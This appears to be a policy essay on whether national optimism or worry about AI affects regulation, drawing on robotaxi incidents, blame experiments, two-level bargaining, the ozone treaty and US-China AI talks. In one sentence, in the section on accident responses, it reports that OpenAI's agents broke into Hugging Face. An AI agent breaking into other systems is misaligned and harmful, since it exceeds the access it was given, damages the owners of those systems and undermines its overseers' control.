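In October 2026 Waymo operated about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, as Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

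Apollo Go has reached more places than Waymo, with operations or tests in 30 cities in China and abroad by October, but its cars drive less. They covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026). Waymo adds about 50 million miles (80 million kilometres) a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), or about 2.4 times as much.

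These figures cover only one company in each country. China also has several smaller fleets, including that of Pony.ai, which earned about 40% of its revenue from robotaxis in the third quarter, according to TMTPost. Those fleets would together have to drive 46 million kilometres a quarter, more than Apollo Go does, for China to match Waymo alone. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the more optimistic country has not deployed robotaxis faster, at least relative to its population.

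Waymo can grow in a wary country because it needs only a minority of willing customers. Seven percent of American adults is roughly 19 million people. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that tens of thousands of people had already signed up when the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Everyone else has to share the road with the cars and has no simple way to refuse them.

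Local attitudes do not explain where Waymo has deployed its cars either. Its largest fleets are in San Francisco, with more than 1,200 vehicles, and Los Angeles, with more than 900, according to Bloomberg figures in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). San Francisco's officials had opposed robotaxi expansion. In Los Angeles County, most residents doubt that robotaxis are safe, and only 5% had recently used one, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

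The power to grant permits matters more. California's state agencies license robotaxis, and its cities cannot veto the licenses. In August 2023 the state allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the city's objections. Waymo also has a wealthy parent company and raised $5 billion in debt in September 2026 to expand, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

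National industrial policy supports Chinese driverless car companies, but they need permission for each stage of deployment in each city. A company first tests its cars on the road, then runs "demonstration operations" with paying passengers, and finally applies for full commercial approval. The carmaker Xpeng reached the demonstration stage in Guangzhou in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). City governments also worry about jobs. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan asked the authorities to limit the robotaxi service Apollo Go because it was taking work from drivers.

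India and Britain fit the claim that optimism weakens pressure for safety measures even less well. Indians are among the most trusting in the Ipsos survey, but the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars into India because drivers would lose their jobs. In 2024 Britain passed a law to permit self-driving vehicles, and Apollo Go is now testing its cars in London. Yet in a 2025 YouGov poll, 85% of Britons said they would choose a taxi with a human driver even if a driverless one were as cheap and convenient.

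### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking to avoid conflicts with its own self-driving system. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency had been watching a television programme on a phone.

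Uber stopped its tests immediately, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Ducey had invited Uber to Arizona and promoted the state's light regulation. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that by spring 73% of American drivers were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up ten points from December. A fatal Tesla crash in the same month as Uber's may also have contributed to the increase.

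The crash did not lead to a stricter state law. Arizona's government, which welcomed the industry, punished Uber but left the state's rules almost unchanged. Waymo began carrying paying passengers in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, that December. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The federal road-safety agency did not require companies to report crashes involving automated cars until 2021.

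### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permits after an accident that a human driver started. On 2 October 2023 that driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

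Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and had not told the officials that the car had dragged the woman.

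Both the accident and this silence damaged Cruise. The company withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report with the federal road-safety agency and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Waymo, which had not been involved, continued to carry passengers in San Francisco.

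Nationally, the accident did not raise fear much, if at all. Fear had already jumped in AAA's survey in early 2023. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reports that in the next survey, after the accident, 66% of drivers were afraid and 25% were unsure. Only 9% trusted the cars, so there was little trust to lose. California already had the power to suspend permits, so it did not need a new rule to stop Cruise. Starting in July 2026, a later state law lets police issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules.

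### Tongling, 2025

The deadliest of these cases involved a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car. On 29 March 2025, three university students died near Tongling, in eastern China, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. Xiaomi said the car had been steering itself at 116 km/h before it reached roadworks. The car warned the driver only seconds before the impact.

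The deaths caused an outcry online, and Xiaomi's shares fell by more than 5% on 1 April. On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, China's industry ministry met almost 60 carmaker representatives. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and to stop testing unfinished software on customers through remote updates. In September the ministry proposed compulsory safety standards for such systems.

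Buyers either forgave Xiaomi quickly or never blamed it. The company received about 289,000 orders within an hour of launching its next car in June 2025. People who order a car are not typical of the public, but the orders suggest that officials can act strictly after an accident even when many customers remain enthusiastic.

### Wuhan and California, 2026

In 2026 about 100 robotaxis went out of control in Wuhan, and the authorities suspended robotaxi permits for several months (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). The freeze also applied to companies other than Baidu, whose cars had caused it. Baidu's competitor Momenta received a licence to test in Shenzhen after the freeze ended in July (Tessier, *Robotaxis en Chine*, 2026). In August the government announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles (Zhang, *China unveils first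 mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, in the state-run *China Daily*, 2026). The incident may have sped up those rules, but officials had already been working on vehicle standards before it happened.

California was more lenient after a similar failure. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo paused its service for about a day, and the state let it resume. A month later a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation within a week. California may have become stricter since. ITBear's *Waymo被禁上加州高速，自动驾驶出租车监管收紧* (2026) reported in November that the state had barred Waymo from its freeways.

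| Case | Harm | Main official response | Companies affected | Later rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | One person killed | Tests suspended after 8 days | Uber | No stricter state law |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | One person seriously injured | Permits suspended after 22 days | Cruise | Police notices to companies, from July 2026 |
| Xiaomi, China, 2025 | Three people killed | Ministry's orders after 18 days | All carmakers | Limits on advertising and updates; proposed standards |
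| Apollo Go, China, 2026 | About 100 cars out of control | Permits suspended for several months | Baidu and competitors | Mandatory safety rules announced in August |

China responded about as quickly as the American states did, and its measures covered the whole industry, whereas Arizona and California each acted against one company. If optimism made regulators more tolerant of accidents, China's response should have been slower or milder. It was not stricter in every way, since California's suspension helped to destroy Cruise, while Apollo Go was expanding again within months. But there is no sign in these cases that public optimism makes regulators more lenient.

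In three of the four cases, officials could act within weeks because the companies needed permission to operate, which the officials could withdraw. Chatbot developers in the United States need no such permission. California, for example, didn't sue until nearly four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a lawsuit does not take a product off the market.

### Do people blame machines more than humans?

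Experiments can separate the effect of prior attitudes from the effect of a country's politics. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu gave 1,267 people short descriptions of road accidents that differed only in whether a human or a computer was driving. People judged the accident to be more serious when a self-driving car was involved, even if somebody else had caused it. The affect heuristic seemed to explain the difference. People already had more negative feelings about self-driving cars, and these made the crash feel worse and seem less acceptable.

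This experiment is direct evidence that optimism can make people more forgiving of accidents. Someone who likes self-driving cars should react to a self-driving car crash more as they would to an ordinary car crash. But the experiment measured first reactions to fictional accidents, and those reactions may not last or lead to any political demand.

Blame is more complicated when a person and a machine share control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the car. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors likewise charged the employee and not the company. If people generally react this way, they may put too little pressure on companies whose systems depend on a distracted human to correct them. However, Liu and Du (2022) reported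 experiments in which people blamed the automation more, so the result may depend on the scenario or on who is asked.

People who trust self-driving cars may still expect them to be safer than human drivers. In another 2019 study, Liu and colleagues surveyed residents of Tianjin, China, and found that they would tolerate the risk of self-driving cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo may already meet that standard. A 2025 study by its own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. That would make them more than six times as safe (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7). If the estimate is right, tolerating some accidents is reasonable, and public demands for a ban after each one could cause more deaths than they prevent.

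### Forgiveness and betrayal

Optimism could also have the opposite effect, because people may feel betrayed when something they trusted hurts them. In one experiment from Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff's 2003 study of this reaction, participants chose between two airbags. One left a 2% risk of dying in a serious crash. The other cut that risk to 1% but added a 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would kill the driver. The second airbag was safer, with a total risk of about 1.01%, yet many people chose the first. They seemed willing to accept extra danger to avoid being killed by a device meant to protect them.

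A self-driving car sold as safer than a human driver is a device of this kind, so a hopeful public might react to a fatal crash with more anger than one that had expected the worst. The two effects can also coexist, since hopeful people may forgive an accident that looks like bad luck but turn against a company that exaggerated its product's abilities or hid what went wrong. Officials made a similar distinction in California, where Cruise's incomplete account counted heavily against it, and in China, where the ministry's first orders after the Xiaomi crash dealt with misleading advertisements.

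There is better evidence that people are more forgiving when they like a technology than that optimism makes a betrayal worse. Koehler and Gershoff did not study AI or compare optimists with pessimists. An experiment could do both by describing the same robotaxi crash to all participants, randomly varying whether the company reported it honestly, and testing whether people who had trusted the cars reacted more strongly to a cover-up.

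People who like driverless cars, and would forgive a company for one crash, can still want the industry regulated. In June 2026, FOX 26 Houston reported a poll in which Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

The accident cases cannot separate the effect of public mood from that of the type of government. China's public is hopeful about AI, but its one-party state can also freeze an industry's permits without a vote or a long court case, and has its own reasons to prevent disorder on the streets. The United States has a worried public, competitive elections and fifty states with different rules. South Korea, where Waymo plans to operate, could be a better test, because its public is relatively relaxed about AI and can vote its government out after an accident.

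## What differences in national mood do to international agreement

Domestic law gives a country only partial protection from AI, because people anywhere can download a model that a foreign company has published, and an AI agent can attack computers across a border. Countries with strict rules therefore have a reason to seek agreements with lenient ones, and differences in public mood could make those agreements harder to reach.

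### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries, interest groups and voters at another, and a deal must be acceptable at both. A government's win-set is the range of agreements it could get accepted at home, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

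Suppose two countries, one worried about AI and the other hopeful, are negotiating a common standard for testing advanced AI. The standard's strictness can range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict). The worried country would reject anything below 4 as too weak and anything above 9 as too expensive. The hopeful country would accept anything up to 5.

| | Worried country accepts | Hopeful country accepts | Possible deals |
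|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 to 9 | 0 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Hopeful country grows more hopeful | 4 to 9 | 0 to 3 | None |
| Worried country insists on more | 4.8 to 9 | 0 to 5 | 4.8 to 5 |
| Worried country insists on too much | 5.5 to 9 | 0 to 5 | None |

In the second row, greater optimism in one country prevents an agreement even though opinion in the other hasn't changed. The third row illustrates the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that a negotiator who clearly can't make concessions has an advantage. During talks on the Panama Canal, for example, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A worried public can help its government in the same way, but if it demands too much, there is no deal. The hopeful government can also use the tactic by claiming that its voters or companies would accept nothing above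 4.2.

It is less obvious why a worried public would reject a weak deal. Putnam points out that people deciding on an agreement have to compare it with no agreement, not with the agreement they would prefer. For people who fear AI, no agreement may be the worst result, because the other country would then face no international limits. So worry could make a public more willing to accept a standard of 2, as long as each country may keep stricter rules at home. Refusing makes more sense if the deal would replace those stricter rules or make people think the problem was solved. An agreement that sets only a minimum removes much of the worried public's reason to refuse. It doesn't give the hopeful country more reason to agree, because that country sees little danger and so loses little by refusing.

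The model also works where the public has no vote, because ratification in Putnam's sense need not be democratic. In 1930, for instance, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's win-set depends mainly on what Party leaders and the ministries for security and industry will accept. Public optimism limits them only if they fear trouble from a disappointed public. Chinese leaders can therefore accept a strict standard more easily than an elected government with the same public could, but they can less easily claim that public opinion prevents them from making concessions. Still, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that China's leaders have at times allowed nationalist protests to show foreign governments that they could not back down.

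National averages also hide potential allies. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Each policy already had supporters inside the government that adopted it, but they had been losing the argument at home until foreign pressure helped them. China's AI safety specialists and the Americans who want federal testing rules could play a similar part, whatever most people in their countries think of AI.

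### What people want from international rules

The proposals in the seven-country experiment also varied in whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, international rules led national ones by about 3 percentage points, a quarter of safety's lead over innovation.

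Mood explains this pattern poorly. Chinese and Indian respondents both cared little whether rules put safety first, yet they disagreed about international rules. British and American respondents both clearly preferred safety, but they also disagreed about international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in the United States and China, the two dominant AI powers, are less willing to share control because their countries have an advantage to protect, as research on trade and the environment has also found. Putnam likewise expected people in more self-sufficient countries to lose less when talks fail. This reluctance hurts the prospects for a treaty because those two countries' participation matters most.

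Respondents' preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's systems most directly threaten another's people. The well-off "elite" respondents cared less about safety than others did, but did not differ from them in this preference. Half the international proposals aimed to promote innovation, so the preference does not show that respondents wanted strict rules.

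Public support for international enforcement seems to be growing. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour is internationalism back* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of people in an Ipsos survey thought international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, such as pollution, up from a little over half in 2025. The question did not mention AI, and people may feel differently about a technology they expect to make their country richer.

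An agreement also requires some trust in the other side. In its 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively:

| | Trust (median of 25 countries) | Do not trust (median) | Americans who trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

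An American president would struggle to defend a treaty that relied on China's word, since 76% of Americans do not trust China to regulate AI. Independent inspection would matter more to Americans than exactly how strict the treaty's rules were. In Japan, only 7% trusted China to regulate AI.

Optimism seems to make foreign regulators more acceptable, which is the opposite of its effect in the worked example. Poushter and colleagues found that in Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In Mexico, the figures for trust in China were 56% and 32%. A hopeful public might therefore accept only mild international rules but worry less about whether other countries will keep them. However, some people may just be more trusting of both technology and governments. Trust also depends heavily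 on people's general opinion of the foreign country. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not.

A newer survey by the British research firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and geopolitical rivalry, according to GZERO Media (2026). Many said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

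The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that most people in 11 of the 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and France, thought China had overtaken the United States in AI. But it also reports that people trusted their own country's models most, and that more than three-quarters thought it important to keep their data in their own country. That wish for national control could make people suspicious of international inspectors, even if they support international rules in principle.

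### Does a hopeful rival make others less careful?

Some people fear that a country with a hopeful public will race ahead and that more cautious countries will then relax their rules to keep up. Those who make this argument most openly, such as David Sacks in his warning about American pessimism, want fewer rules. Castro's *The U.S. May Lose the AI Race Because of An Unchecked Techno-Panic* had similarly warned that Americans' lack of enthusiasm was a weakness as China challenged the United States for leadership in AI. People who favour safety rules fear the same chain of events but conclude that countries need to agree on limits.

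The first half of the argument is weak. American companies have kept their lead in AI even as the American public became one of the world's most worried about it. Waymo likewise overtook its Chinese rivals although most Americans distrust driverless cars. Money and computer chips seem to matter more than public mood. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Chinese AI developers have invested far less than American ones, and that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions human-level or superhuman AI.

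There is more evidence for the second half of the argument, that rivalry leads politicians and companies to resist rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In July 2026 Sacks used the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His argument relied only on the strength of a Chinese product, so it would have worked equally well if the Chinese public had been gloomy about AI.

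American talk of an AI race can also affect the safety debate in China. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that talk of a race is changing how the public and policymakers in both countries understand US-China relations.

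National polling has produced similar results to the polls in Iowa and Ohio that put AI safety ahead of competition with China. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them favoured strict rules than opposed them. The conservative Heritage Foundation makes a related point in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, citing a poll in which 57% opposed using a defence bill to override state AI laws and 19% supported it.

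Most of these voters care whether the United States leads in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. Interest may depend on how the question is worded, since 22% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that leading the world in AI was not too important or not at all important. In RAND's survey, people who knew AI applications better cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. Many Americans may therefore want to lead more because of the benefits they expect from AI than because they fear a rival.

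### Experiments on rivalry

An experiment can show whether mentioning China changes people's views, which a poll asking them to choose between safety and beating China can't do. The existing experiments only come close to answering this question.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, tested three messages. One urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said whether they supported more spending on military AI, and whether they supported cooperation with China, which could include common safety standards.

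The message about staying ahead hardly changed anyone's views. Only the plain warning about war had a clear effect, and it lowered support for military spending. People also saw little conflict between the two policies, as their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). But everyone in the experiment, including those who received no message, had first read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. The experiment therefore shows that a further nationalist argument did little, but not what effect the first mention of a rival has.

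Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed about 3,500 people in each of five EU countries about six ways of regulating or taxing technology at work and online. Some respondents also read that the policy would protect particular people, some read that it would have an economic cost, and some read both. The economic argument reduced support, and it outweighed the argument about protection when people read both. For two of the six policies, the stated cost was slower growth and a country "less economically competitive compared to other countries". The study is the best evidence that fear of falling behind can weaken support for rules. But the economic argument did not name a rival or separate competitiveness from growth, and the policies protected jobs and small businesses rather than people's safety.

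An experiment in China found a clearer effect of rivalry itself. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports that people became more willing to give private companies their data after researchers reminded them of the technology competition with the United States or of American sanctions. The effect was stronger among men and graduates, and the study suggests nationalism as the reason. Sharing data means accepting a personal risk for what may feel like a national cause, though it isn't the same as opposing safety rules.

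Research on climate policy gives some reason to doubt that the public insists on its country matching what a rival does. In experiments in the United States and China, published in 2019, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that support for the Paris climate agreement fell little when people learned that other countries were failing to meet their promises. However, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that people in four rich democracies supported a climate agreement more when more countries joined it. AI could also be different from climate, because a country that leads in AI may gain military power over the others.

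A direct test would be a survey about one safety rule, such as compulsory testing before release, with respondents randomly assigned to be told that China has adopted the rule, that China has refused it, or nothing about China. If support fell only among those told that China had refused, it would mean that the public wants an agreement and does not oppose the rule itself.

### Why uneven concern did not stop the ozone treaty

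Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, although public concern about the ozone layer differed between countries. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. After chemists warned of the danger in 1974, many American shoppers stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. The British and French publics were less concerned, and their governments resisted strict limits that would hurt their chemical companies. Many people in poorer countries had more reason to want a cheap refrigerator than to worry about ozone.

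The Montreal Protocol succeeded because its terms changed what governments could accept, without first making their publics equally worried. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the worked example, payments like these could raise the hopeful country's limit from 3 to 4 and make a deal possible again.

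The treaty also suited powerful interests. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the American government expected the benefits to far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986, and companies could develop substitutes. The first version required countries only to halve CFC use, which made it easier to sign. Governments tightened it once they saw that substitutes worked.

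AI has no such substitute, and dangerous models are harder to count than tonnes of gas. But governments could still use some of the same methods, such as offering countries whose publics are hopeful about AI access to advanced chips and models in exchange for testing, and restricting sales to countries that refuse. This would appeal to those publics' hopes instead of trying to frighten them.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

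In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks. Later hosts broadened the subject. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britons showed the strongest preference for safety in the seven-country experiment, so British voters did not force their government's refusal, but they did not visibly punish it either.

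India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its official themes were people, planet and progress. The final declaration was voluntary, and both the United States and China endorsed it. The summit still addressed safety, including at an event described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, where the organiser warned that companies were already spending billions, and perhaps trillions, of dollars racing to advance AI.

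The Indian government's plans for growth and its wish to speak for poorer countries explain the agenda's change of emphasis better than the Indian public's optimism does. The change had already begun in Paris, and French people are more worried about AI than Indians are. Indians also prefer international rules to national ones. A voluntary declaration that imposes no burden on anyone is also a poor test of Putnam's theory, because no government needed to persuade its public to accept it.

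### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). It reports that former American officials argued the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. When President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

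The channel could matter in an emergency, such as an AI agent from one country attacking computers in the other, but it doesn't limit either country's AI development. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

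Public opinion doesn't seem to have constrained either side. Americans overwhelmingly distrust China on AI, but President Trump could agree to talk without asking the Senate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had argued in the spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard, later became a leading figure in the talks. The Chinese public was hopeful about AI, had no vote, and had little reason to object to an incident channel.

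The American public's distrust of China would be a bigger obstacle to a binding treaty than Chinese optimism about AI. Thirty-four of the hundred US senators could block the treaty, and opponents could use that distrust against it. A president can often avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but a successor can cancel that more easily, so China would have less reason to rely on it.

### The Manchester Compact

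On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It has four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
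- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain wants to agree the compact in 2027, during its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India, South Korea and the EU. The publics of these members have very different moods. The group also works by consensus, which makes a strict text difficult to agree. When many countries negotiate, a deal must be strict enough for the most demanding country and no stricter than the least willing one will accept. If 19 members could accept a standard of 6 and one could accept only 2, the group could agree on 2 at most.

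Britain could seek a stricter agreement without the reluctant countries, but Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, in its account of a *Politico* report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles, but does not mention voters' optimism.

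British voters do not seem to have prompted the plan either, although many would probably welcome it. In *UK AI Compass*, a survey of nearly 3,000 people, 69% were concerned about the direction of AI and 80% did not trust the government to manage it. Burnham's announcement instead cited briefings from the government's AI Security Institute and talks with the heads of AI companies, who had persuaded him that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. It also cited a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which he suspected the attackers had used AI to carry out.

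Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If worried voters were limiting what the government could accept, we might instead expect it to pass a strict law at home first and then tell other countries that it could accept nothing weaker. Seeking agreement first avoids putting British companies under stricter rules than their competitors, but it gives up the bargaining advantage that Schelling described.

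An accident could be faster than diplomacy at changing what governments are able to accept. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that a crisis could lead to global coordination and that governments should prepare for one now. A crisis might worry hopeful publics enough that they accept stricter rules. But if people blamed a rival country, they might instead demand that their own country develop AI faster.
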